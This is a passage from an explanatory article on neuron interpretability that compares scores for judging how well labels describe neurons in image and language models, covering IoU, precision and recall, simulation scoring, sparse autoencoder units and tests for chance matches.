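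The paper's method for speeding up the search for formulas may also work less well on text. It estimates how far two concepts can overlap from the largest rectangle that fits inside each concept and the smallest that fits around it. For one-dimensional data, La Rosa replaces the outer rectangle with the stretch from the concept's first occurrence to its last. A car fills much of the rectangle around it, but the stretch from the first past-tense verb in a paragraph to the last may cover nearly the whole paragraph, so the estimate would rule out few formulas.

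### Labels that are too broad

IoU tends to rise as formulas get longer, and the two token-level measures help explain why. Adding a concept with OR enlarges the label, so activation coverage can't fall, but detection accuracy can. Adding one with AND or AND NOT shrinks the label, so activation coverage can't rise. When neuron B's label changes from "past-tense verb" to "past-tense verb OR past participle", its activation coverage rises from 0.50 to 0.89, while its detection accuracy falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. With the label "any token", activation coverage would be 1, but detection accuracy would fall to 0.09.

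In their main image experiment, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco compared single-concept labels with formulas of up to three concepts for the neurons' highest activations. The formulas raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but activation coverage barely changed, from 0.14 to 0.15. They attribute the higher IoU to the longer formulas, and report several measures together because each has a weakness when used alone. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* adds that the highest attainable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be of any length. A formula's IoU therefore means little unless we know the maximum length allowed.

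*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* also measured how often the usual beam search misses the best formula. On a dataset with many overlapping concepts, beam search missed it for 9% of neurons in one image model, 23% in another and 39% in a third. Finding the best formula brought only a small gain in the third model, where the average IoU for the affected neurons rose from 0.039 to 0.041. The paper's method would be slower on text because it gets exact values for places that carry only one label, and a word like "chased" can be a verb, a past-tense form and an instance of "chased" at once.

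Some of the formulas that beam search found had the same IoU as the best one but a different meaning. A formula for one image neuron was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it provides no evidence for this. The formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" covers exactly the same pixels without the unsupported implication. The same thing can happen in text. If no chapter title in a corpus contains a past-tense verb, "(past-tense verb OR noun) AND NOT chapter title" covers the same tokens as "past-tense verb OR (noun AND NOT chapter title)", so no coverage measure can distinguish them on that corpus.

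A label can be far too broad even without a long formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced human annotation with a model that marks the parts of an image that match any concept a user types in. They tested it on a network trained to recognise bird species, and compared it with a segmentation model limited to a fixed list of everyday concepts. These are the average scores for the neurons' highest activations:

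| Source of labels | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Concepts typed in by the user | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Labels from the fixed list, such as "bird" and "animal", accounted for most of the neurons' firing (high activation coverage), but the neurons fired on only a tiny part of what the labels covered. Someone comparing the methods by activation coverage alone would have chosen the wrong one.

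People can make the same mistake. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 participants to rate labels from 1 to 5 after looking at samples of where a neuron fired. For the bird network, participants rated the fixed-list labels higher on average for alignment (3.83 versus 3.32) but much lower for relevance to the task (2.59 versus 4.30). They had little opportunity to see how many birds the neuron didn't fire on. Anyone who names a text neuron by reading the passages that activate it most strongly has the same problem.

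For text, a language model could label tokens for any concept someone can describe, as the segmentation model does for images. The result would still depend on the labelling method. On images with human annotations, the segmentation model's labels for typed-in concepts gave slightly better scores than the human annotations for the highest activations, with an average IoU of 0.079 against 0.070. But the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their concepts. In one case, the explanation was "CD player" with human annotations and "video player" with the model's.

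### The rest of the activation range

A label for a neuron's strongest activations can leave out most of what the neuron responds to. To describe the rest, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco sorted each neuron's non-zero activations into five groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar values together. The lowest and highest values in each group became the limits of an activation range. They then searched for the best formula within each range, so every neuron got five labels. These are the average scores for neurons in the last layer of ResNet18, an image model:

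| Activation range | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Sample coverage | Explanation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The weakest activations had the highest alignment scores, but their labels were mostly mixtures of colours and very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey". When the researchers ran the same search on untrained networks, every activation range got these default labels, which cover so much of most images that they overlap with almost any pattern of firing. In a sample of 128 trained neurons, the lowest range had a default label 93% of the time, the second range 37% and the higher ranges almost never. In a layer without ReLU, where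 activations can be negative, the default labels were concentrated in the middle range, around zero. A high score for weak activations therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network.

In the higher ranges, the labels often became more specific as activation increased. For example, one neuron responded to streets in increasingly narrow contexts. Other neurons had unrelated labels in different ranges, such as one with labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks. The researchers examined 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, though they caution that these judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% for the highest activations alone.

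We can't assume that language models have the same pattern, but if they do, it affects how we name a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is above 3 on past-tense verbs and between 1 and 3 on other verbs. We would call it a past-tense neuron with a threshold of 3 but a verb neuron with a threshold of 1.

Dividing activations into ranges also limits detection accuracy. If a neuron fires on 400 of the 500 past-tense verbs, 200 in a middle range and 200 in a high one, its recall is 0.40 in each range but 0.80 overall. Low recall in one range therefore doesn't show that the neuron misses the concept.

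### Multiplying precision by recall

The simplest way to make a score depend on coverage in both directions is to multiply precision by recall. Rearranging the equation for 1/IoU shows how the product is related to IoU:

IoU = PR / (1 − (1 − P)(1 − R))

The denominator is never more than 1, so the product of precision and recall is never higher than IoU. The two scores are equal when precision or recall is perfect. They usually rank neurons in the same order, but not always. A neuron with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 has a product of 0.50, while a neuron with 0.7 for both has 0.49. IoU reverses the order, with 0.50 for the first neuron and 0.54 for the second, because for a given product, IoU is higher when precision and recall are closer together.

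The table adds two neurons to the three from the example corpus. Neuron D fires on 320 tokens, 300 of them past-tense verbs, and neuron E fires on 110, 100 of them past-tense verbs. A, D and E never fire on the same token.

| Neuron | Precision | Recall | Precision × recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
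| D | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| E | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| A, D and E together | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

By precision alone, A is the best neuron in the table. Once we multiply by recall, it is the worst.

A's last-place ranking depends on the label. Suppose the corpus contains 62 past-tense verbs of speech, such as "said" and "replied", and A's 57 correct firings are all on these. Measured against "past-tense verb of speech", A has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.92 and an IoU of 0.88, the best match in this example. Its recall for past-tense verbs in general was only 0.11 because that label was too broad. Gurnee and colleagues also interpret high precision with low recall as a sign that the label may be too broad, so it is worth trying a narrower one before dismissing a neuron.

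Narrowing a label to fit a neuron can go too far. For any neuron, someone could define the label "tokens on which this neuron fires", which would have perfect precision and recall but explain nothing. To count as evidence, a narrower label should fit new text, and a person or program should be able to apply it without seeing the activations.

### Several neurons for one concept

None of A, D and E has an IoU above 0.58, but together they fire on 490 tokens, of which 457 are past-tense verbs. If we count the group as firing whenever any of the three fires, its IoU is 0.86, well above C's 0.61. A layer can therefore have high recall for a concept even if each neuron's recall is low. A search that scored neurons one at a time would rank C first and might never try this group.

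Combining neurons in this way can only raise recall, so a group can have high recall without representing the concept. Fifty neurons that each fire on a random 5% of tokens would together catch about 92% of past-tense verbs, but also about 92% of all other tokens. Low precision would reveal this problem, but not a more realistic one, in which a layer might have one neuron for "was", another for "said" and another for "went". A group of such neurons could cover most of the past-tense verbs in a corpus with high precision, even if the layer represented only individual words and not the past tense in general. A coverage figure for a group should be reported with the number of neurons in it and calculated on text that wasn't used to choose them.

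One can also count a group as firing only when all its members fire, which tends to raise precision and can't raise recall. Suppose a neuron F fires on all 500 past-tense verbs and on 1,000 nouns, for a precision of 0.33. B fires on 450 of the verbs and on 450 other tokens, for a precision of 0.50. If B fires on none of F's nouns, the two neurons fire together only on the 450 verbs. The pair then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.90, although neither neuron is a good past-tense detector on its own.

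*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies combinations of this kind in sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of features that are rarely active. One can compare the firing of its units with labels in the same way as for the model's own neurons. In the standard type, which uses ReLU, each unit fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. Separating a concept from others that surround it on all sides takes several boundaries, which together can enclose it.

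On artificial data with that kind of concept, the best single unit had an F1 of 0.41 and a set of seven had 0.89. The gain was much smaller on real text. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, requiring three units to fire together raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.59. Each added unit excludes some sentences that lack the concept, but may also exclude some that have it.

### SAE units and first letters

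Zhang and colleagues also looked for an exact match between SAE units and a very simple concept with unambiguous labels, the first letter of a token. They used 168,964 tokens and 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. For each letter in each SAE, they selected the unit that fired on the fewest tokens overall while covering at least 70% of the tokens that start with that letter.

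Of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter, only 5% were a close match, and no unit matched a letter exactly. In the largest group, 55% of the combinations, the units had a median recall of 0.97 but fired on a set of tokens 2.7 times as large as the concept, which implies a precision of about 0.97 / 2.7 ≈ 0.36. Recall is high partly because the method accepts only units with a recall of at least 0.70. But choosing the unit with the best F1 instead selected the same unit in 63% of cases and still gave close matches in only 5%.

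Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place or slightly later, and the unit for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues describe the SAE's concept as roughly "the letter near the start", though no simple rule they tried fitted well. A rule written by a language model for the "b" unit scored 0.93 on a held-out sample of tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The held-out sample had equal numbers of tokens from each group, so it included too few of the ordinary tokens that a broad rule misclassifies.

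The balance between precision and recall also depended on how the SAE was set up. In one type, the designer fixes the maximum number of units that can be active on each token. The table shows results for three such SAEs with about 65,000 units each, using the unit most closely aligned with a classifier for the letter:

| Average active units per token | Precision for the letter | F1 | Letters for which the unit covers at least half the tokens |
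|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |

With 40 active units, the unit was fairly precise but missed many of the letter's tokens. With 640, such a unit typically covered at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. "This model has a unit for the letter s" could therefore be a reasonable description of one SAE and a poor description of another SAE for the same language model.

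Other units fired on some of the missing tokens. In a smaller SAE, the unit for "s" had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76. It missed 682 test tokens that start with "s", and a unit for the letter sequence "st" fired on 306 of them. Adding that unit would recover those 306 tokens, but 44% of the tokens it fires on don't start with "s", such as "isStatic" and "RestController". So in real data too, a group's coverage has to be weighed against its precision. The "st" unit isn't a subtype of the "s" unit, because each fires on tokens that the other doesn't.

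### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, any single label will have low activation coverage, so the neuron needs more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) automates this for text. PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1%, ranked by the neuron's average activation. It converts each excerpt to a vector that represents its meaning, groups the vectors into five clusters, and has a language model describe what the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster have in common. An earlier analysis had listed an MLP neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept, but PRISM's descriptions of it ranged from quantities to indefinite articles.

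To score a description, the team had a language model write ten texts that fit it. They then used AUROC to compare the neuron's activations on these texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. For MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older method with one description per neuron averaged 0.64. PRISM's five descriptions per neuron averaged 0.65, and the best of the five averaged 0.85. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different single-description method averaged 0.55, while PRISM's descriptions averaged 0.52 and the best averaged 0.71.

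The best of five descriptions tends to score higher than a single one, even if all five are worthless. With ten fitting texts and 1,000 random ones, the AUROC of an unrelated description varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the highest of five independent values would average about 0.61. This advantage seems too small to explain the rise from 0.65 to 0.85, but it makes the comparison with a single description less impressive. The averages give little reason to think that a typical PRISM description is better than one from the older methods.

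These scores also don't measure how much of the neuron's firing the five descriptions cover together. To measure that, one would collect a representative sample of the tokens on which the neuron fires and count how many fit at least one description. PRISM instead draws its excerpts from the top 1% of activations, and Kopf and colleagues found that descriptions based on excerpts with lower activations scored worse. They also acknowledge that five clusters may not capture all of a neuron's concepts, or even the most important ones. Using more clusters raised the score of each neuron's best description but lowered the average score, because the method began to split coherent patterns.

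## Which scores can tell a right label from a wrong one?

Any of these scores will return a number for any neuron and any label, even a plainly wrong one. To find out which scores fall when a label gets worse, Oikarinen and colleagues deliberately corrupted good labels and recalculated the scores. They tested 18 scores, including those from the 19 studies they had reviewed, and call their common framework NeuronEval.

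They explain the idea with six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". The wrong label "animal" still gives perfect precision, because every picture on which the neuron fires shows an animal. The wrong label "dog" gives perfect recall, because the neuron fires on every dog. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.50 for "animal", so it separates the right label from both wrong ones.

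### Spoiling a good label

The missing-labels test makes a neuron's best label too narrow by deleting each positive mark with a probability of one half. This is like labeling a neuron "black cat" when it fires on all cats. The extra-labels test makes a label too broad by marking random inputs until the number of marks has about doubled, like labeling a neuron "animal" when it fires only on dogs.

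A dependable score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted the neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001. A score passed if it fell by that much for over 90% of neurons in both tests, for both real and simulated neurons. The real neurons came from six settings with image models and two with the final layers of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. Each simulated neuron matched its label perfectly, and the labels applied to between 0.01% and 49.9% of the inputs.

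The paper treats the concept as a prediction of the neuron's firing, so its "precision" and "recall" are swapped compared with treating the neuron as a detector of the concept. The same reversal affects balanced accuracy and the areas under both curves, and the paper calls the neuron-as-detector versions of these scores "inverse". The table translates the names and gives the percentage of neurons whose score fell, first for real neurons and then for simulated ones. The last column comes from a second test, on neurons whose function is known.

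| Score, with the neuron as detector | Name in the paper | Missing labels (%) | Extra labels (%) | Known function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correlation | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, roles reversed | AUPRC | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 0.84 |
| F1 | F1-score | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0.81 |
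| IoU | IoU | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0.81 |
| Average precision | Inverse AUPRC | 99 / 100 | 96 / 89.5 | 0.69 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | WPMI | 96 / 100 | 59 / 100 | 0.80 |
| Precision | Recall | 99 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0.67 |
| Recall | Precision | 46 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0.80 |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 53 / 60 | 100 / 100 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, roles reversed | AUC | 95 / 100 | 59 / 60 | 0.77 |
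| Difference of means | MAD | 60 / 60 | 99 / 100 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64 / 60 | 99 / 100 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy, roles reversed | Balanced accuracy | 99 / 100 | 54 / 60 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 24 / 60 | 70 / 70 | 0.72 |
| Correlation, half the sample from top activations | Correlation (T&R) | 88 / 100 | 60 / 44 | 0.66 |
| Correlation of ranks | Spearman | 64 / 67 | 49 / 44 | 0.09 |
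| Correlation of ranks, half the sample from top activations | Spearman (T&R) | 80 / 100 | 60 / 20 | 0.34 |

The first five scores can distinguish a right label from a wrong one. Precision can't penalise a label for being too broad, and recall can't penalise one for being too narrow. AUROC and the difference of means have the same weakness as recall.

The AUPRC that passes is not the average precision that Suau and colleagues used to find expert units. Average precision ranks tokens by the neuron's activation and checks them against the labels, which makes it the paper's "Inverse AUPRC". The paper's plain AUPRC ranks tokens by the label and checks them against the neuron's firing. With 0/1 labels such a ranking has only two levels, and the area becomes

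AUPRC = PR + (1 − P)φ

where φ is the share of all tokens on which the neuron fires. For a neuron that fires rarely, the second term almost disappears and the score is close to precision times recall. Neuron C from the example corpus has an AUPRC of 0.584, while its precision times its recall is 0.578.

Oikarinen and colleagues class average precision as borderline. It passed both tests on real neurons and missed the 90% mark only on simulated ones, because of a single case where the concept covers 49.9% of the inputs. Doubling the label's coverage in that case makes it apply to nearly every input, but average precision falls only from 1 to 0.999. When the concept covered 10% of inputs or fewer, average precision fell in every simulated run. Few linguistic concepts cover half of all tokens, so this failure matters little when searching for past-tense neurons.

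### Why rare concepts break accuracy

In this example, a concept applies to 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a neuron fires on exactly those 100. Every score in the next table is 1 before the label changes.

| Score | After removing half the labels | After doubling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.750 |
| Difference of means | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1 |
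| Recall | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Removing 50 labels creates 50 disagreements between neuron and label. Accuracy divides those 50 by all 10,000 tokens, so it drops by 0.005. IoU divides the 50 remaining matches by the 100 tokens where the neuron fires or the label is present, so it falls by half, to 0.50. If the concept were ten times rarer, accuracy would drop by only 0.0005, less than the test requires, while IoU would still fall to 0.50.

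AUROC is similarly insensitive to missing labels. The 50 tokens that lost their labels join 9,900 others in the group labeled as lacking the concept, where they make up half a percent. The difference of means averages over the same large group, so it also changes little. Extra labels lower both scores far more because the group labeled as having the concept is small, and the neuron doesn't fire on half of the tokens now in it.

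Combining two scores with opposite weaknesses can offset both weaknesses, as F1 does with precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues tried other pairs and found that the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUROC and the harmonic mean of the two balanced accuracies each pass both tests on simulated neurons. They consider these combinations promising but want more thorough study before anyone relies on them.

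Although precision doesn't detect every wrong label, it remains popular because it takes little work to measure. For neuron A, a person has to check only the 60 tokens on which the neuron fires, whereas recall depends on all 10,000 tokens.

### Neurons whose function is known

The final layer of a classifier offers a different check, because training gives each unit there a known label, such as "poodle" or "bus". Oikarinen and colleagues used each score to rate every unit against every label, then measured how well it ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. They summarised this as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means that all correct pairs come first. Averaged over ten settings, this area was 0.88 for correlation, 0.81 for both F1 and IoU, and 0.77 for the paper's AUC.

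These averages don't show how strongly the results depend on which wrong labels are included. In an image model with 1,000 classes, nearly every score was close to perfect. The team then added 400 broader categories, both as labels and as units. Correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.94 and IoU from 1.00 to 0.88, but precision dropped to 0.08, average precision to 0.11 and the difference of means to 0.19. A unit for one breed of dog fires almost only on dogs, so the wrong label "dog" gets excellent precision. Average precision probably fails for a similar reason, since such a unit is likely to activate more on other dogs than on cars and buildings.

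In GPT-2, the test used the output units for the 500 most common tokens, each of which stands for one possible next token. None of these labels contains another, and precision did slightly better than F1 (0.975 against 0.957 in GPT-2 small). Average precision also did well, with 0.93 in GPT-2 small and 0.98 in GPT-2 XL. Grammatical concepts are more like the image categories because they can nest. Past-tense verbs and verbs of speech, for example, are both subsets of verbs. A search that compares average precision across nested labels could easily pick one that is too broad. Comparing neurons for a single fixed label, as an expert-unit search does, avoids that problem.

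### How much a pass is worth

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the two label tests is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be good. Their example is cosine similarity, which passes both tests. Adding 1 to every activation in a bird-recognition model cut cosine similarity's result on known neurons from 0.90 to 0.04 and left every other score unchanged. A score shouldn't depend on such a constant, because the next layer's bias could cancel it without any effect on the model. Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting the means, so adding a constant doesn't change it.

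For correlation, one can work out the result of both tests in advance. If a share π of the tokens carries the label, then on average

after removing half the labels: r′ ≈ r · √((1 − π)/(2 − π))

after doubling the labels: r′ ≈ r · √((1 − 2π)/(2(1 − π)))

For rare concepts, both factors are about 0.71, whatever the neuron responds to. A very weak match with a correlation of 0.05 falls to about 0.035 and counts towards the pass just as a good match does. The pass therefore follows from the formula and is not evidence that a particular label was right.

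IoU, by contrast, passes only if the neuron doesn't fire too often. Suppose a neuron fires at random on 6,000 of 10,000 tokens, including 300 of the 500 past-tense verbs. Its IoU is 300/6,200, or 0.05. Wrongly labelling another 500 random tokens as past-tense verbs adds about 300 matches and raises the IoU to about 600/6,400, or 0.09. Random extra labels raise the IoU whenever a neuron fires on more than half of the unlabelled tokens. Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this case by counting only the top fraction of each neuron's activations as firing, but a gated neuron with a threshold at zero could fire that often.

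The experiments also included no hidden MLP neurons from language models, where language researchers would most want evidence. For the hidden neurons in image models, nobody knows the right label, so the team used the label with the highest IoU, which favors IoU. Even so, IoU and F1 fell for only 57% of neurons in the final layer of a scene classifier when labels went missing, a failure hidden by the averages. Replacing the random changes with real subcategories and supercategories from WordNet gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the results depend on the randomness.

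Both tests measure how a neuron responds to inputs, so a label could pass both even if the neuron's activation has no effect on the model's output.

### Scoring descriptions by simulation

One popular score, the simulation score, fails the extra-labels test because of how researchers choose the text, although its formula is plain correlation. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 hidden MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read excerpts on which the neuron was highly active, along with the activations, and wrote a short description. Then, given only the description and a text, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

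Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons with a score of 0.8 or more, roughly 0.6% of the total. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies, including the original, that use simulation to score descriptions. They point out that a high score may reflect the simulating model's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description.

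Huang and colleagues audited the best of these descriptions. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, then placed these in sentences to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a corpus for text on which the neuron did fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the description. Checking by hand, they found over 95% of the test sentences valid. The neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

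The average F1 was 0.56, although every description had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1. Randomly paired descriptions and neurons had an F1 of zero, so the descriptions contained real information. Within the sample, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1, so a simulation score of 0.95 was no more reliable than one of 0.80. However, the narrow range of simulation scores would weaken any correlation.

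Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of text, because half of the ten excerpts behind each simulation score contained the neuron's top activations. Neuron A from the example corpus shows what this does. It fires on 60 tokens, 57 of them past-tense verbs, and misses the other 443. Over the whole corpus, its firing has a correlation of 0.32 with the label. Now draw 25 tokens on which it fires and 25 at random:

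| | Past-tense verb | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 24 | 1 |
| Neuron doesn't fire | 1 | 24 |

The correlation in this sample is 0.92. Random sampling picks up only about one of the 443 missed verbs. Half of the sample measures precision, and the other half is too small to measure recall well. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same effect on real neurons. When they used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, correlation passed the extra-labels test on 60% of neurons, down from nearly all of them.

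EleutherAI illustrates the resulting error with a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" fits every firing but also covers many uses of "stop" that don't make the unit fire. Simulation scoring penalizes such broad descriptions only lightly. Bills and colleagues had already found a "don't stop" neuron, and their list of contributions credits Leo Gao with finding it and with first noticing that the descriptions were too broad.

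The firing threshold may also explain part of the gap. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from strong activations, so a description can fit the strong activations but not the weak ones. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025 and 2026 versions), a follow-up on image models, found that descriptions based only on the highest activations were too specific to account for the lower ones. The same description can therefore be too broad, because it covers inputs on which the neuron does not fire, and too narrow, because it leaves out inputs that activate the neuron weakly.

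Oversampling strong activations doesn't skew the score if the calculation gives each sampled input the weight it has in the full corpus. It does make the score noisier, because a few random tokens then represent thousands. The 2026 version of *Beyond Top Activations* planned for 180 inputs per neuron and three human raters per input, at about $2.20 for each pair of neuron and description. It still expected an error of 20% to 25% in the correlation.

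Generating new text avoids the search for rare examples but introduces missing labels. In PRISM, some of the 1,000 random texts used for comparison may fit the description, but they count as negatives. AUROC suits this set-up because missing labels barely affect it, but for the same reason it can't detect that a description is too narrow. The same is true of the Gini coefficient, which *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists among current measures and which also compares activations on generated and natural text. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using generated text for one of F1's two components, precision and recall, and corpus text for the other.

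How an evaluation's examples are constructed can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studies such structural shortcuts in several evaluation datasets, including 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release.

Even a perfect simulation score would not show what role the neuron plays in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the same description would score equally well in both cases.

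### Matches by chance

Searching a whole model can turn up many false matches by chance, whichever score is used. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Suppose that none of them tracks a certain concept. If a researcher tests each neuron for an association with the concept at a 5% significance level, about 23,000 will pass.

The highest correlation that arises by chance depends on the number of examples. For n independent examples, the correlation between an unrelated neuron and the label varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The highest of 458,752 such values will be nearly five standard deviations above zero, which is a correlation of about 0.05 with 10,000 examples but about 0.45 with 100. A neuron picked from the whole model using 100 labelled sentences can therefore score well without any connection to the concept,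 but its high score would not hold on new sentences.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For one concept in Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron would need a p-value below about 0.0000001. For 50 concepts, the limit is 50 times lower.

A permutation test uses the data to estimate how high scores can get by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, recalculates the score for every neuron and every concept, and records the highest. After many shuffles, a real score counts as significant if it beats the highest score in at least 95% of them. This "max-statistic" version corrects for the number of neurons and allows for neurons that behave alike, which the Bonferroni correction treats as separate chances to be wrong. A few hundred shuffles are enough, while a p-value small enough for the Bonferroni limit would take over nine million.

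Shuffling labels is valid only if the examples are interchangeable, and tokens in a text are not. Past-tense verbs cluster in narrative passages, and many neurons stay active over whole passages. Shuffling token by token breaks up the clusters, so it underestimates how well a neuron and a label can match by chance. Sliding the entire sequence of labels along the corpus by a random distance instead keeps the clusters together.

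Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, combined a permutation test with two measures. Saliency is the mutual information between a neuron's activations and a concept's labels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Selectivity is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency:

selectivity(neuron, concept) = saliency(neuron, concept) / Σ saliency(neuron, c), summed over all concepts c

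Mutual information wasn't among the 18 scores in NeuronEval, but it responds to both kinds of spoiled label. For the perfect neuron, which fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, it falls from 0.081 bits to 0.035 when half the labels are removed and to 0.061 when the number of labels doubles.

Selectivity depends heavily on the list of concepts. Suppose a neuron has a saliency of 0.3 for past-tense verbs, 0.2 for verbs and 0.1 for nouns. Its selectivity for past-tense verbs is 0.5. Adding a near-duplicate of that concept, also with a saliency of 0.3, lowers the selectivity to 0.33, although the neuron hasn't changed. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller sets of concepts tend to give higher values.

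The measures were built for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and tested on records from a hospital emergency department, with diagnostic codes as the concepts. The "neurons" were the 192 output dimensions of each of 24 layers. Each shuffle moved all of a patient visit's codes together, so that a specific code always stayed with its broader category. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for any concept. The formulas are not specific to tables, but this result can't be used to estimate how many neurons would pass in a language model.

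An earlier paper, *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026), shows how much the test for chance matters. Knauer and Rodner ranked the neurons for each concept by mutual information and scored each neuron by how few others did at least as well. The top-ranked neuron always gets the maximum score, however weak its match. One of their four best pairs had that maximum and a p-value of 1.00. The pairs for congenital malformations and transport accidents were significant, but the p-values came from formulas that assume independent neurons and independent concepts, which Knauer and Rodner say ignores the structure of both. Neither diagnosis appears among the best matches in the later paper, though the model version, saliency measure and minimum number of cases per diagnosis had also changed.

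With enough text, even a very weak match can also be statistically significant. With a million independent tokens, a correlation of about 0.005 would be significant after Bonferroni correction for the number of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron that fires on all verbs would easily pass a permutation test for past tense, because passing is only evidence that the neuron and the label are related. Choosing between "verb" and "past-tense verb" still requires a score such as IoU or correlation, calculated for both labels on text not used in the search.

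## How do probing classifiers pick out neurons?

Correlation, IoU and average precision score one neuron at a time, so they can miss a concept that several neurons represent together. Suppose neuron G's activation rises by 1 on past-tense verbs and by 3 on any verb in formal text, while neuron H's activation is 3 on verbs in formal text and 0 on other verbs. Subtracting H's activation from G's cancels the effect of formal text, so the difference is 1 higher on past-tense verbs than on other verbs.

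| | G | H | G − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, formal text | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Past tense, informal text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other tense, formal text | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Other tense, informal text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four kinds of verb are equally common, G has an AUROC of 0.75 and a correlation of only 0.32 with the past tense. H has an AUROC of 0.5 and a correlation of zero. But G − H is 1 on every past-tense verb and 0 on every other verb.

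A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, so it can compute G − H by giving G a positive weight and H an equally large negative one.

In one layer of a Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found three hidden MLP neurons that fire on the phrase "social security" and mostly don't fire when only one of the two words appears. Each also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the team looked at.

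### Linear probes

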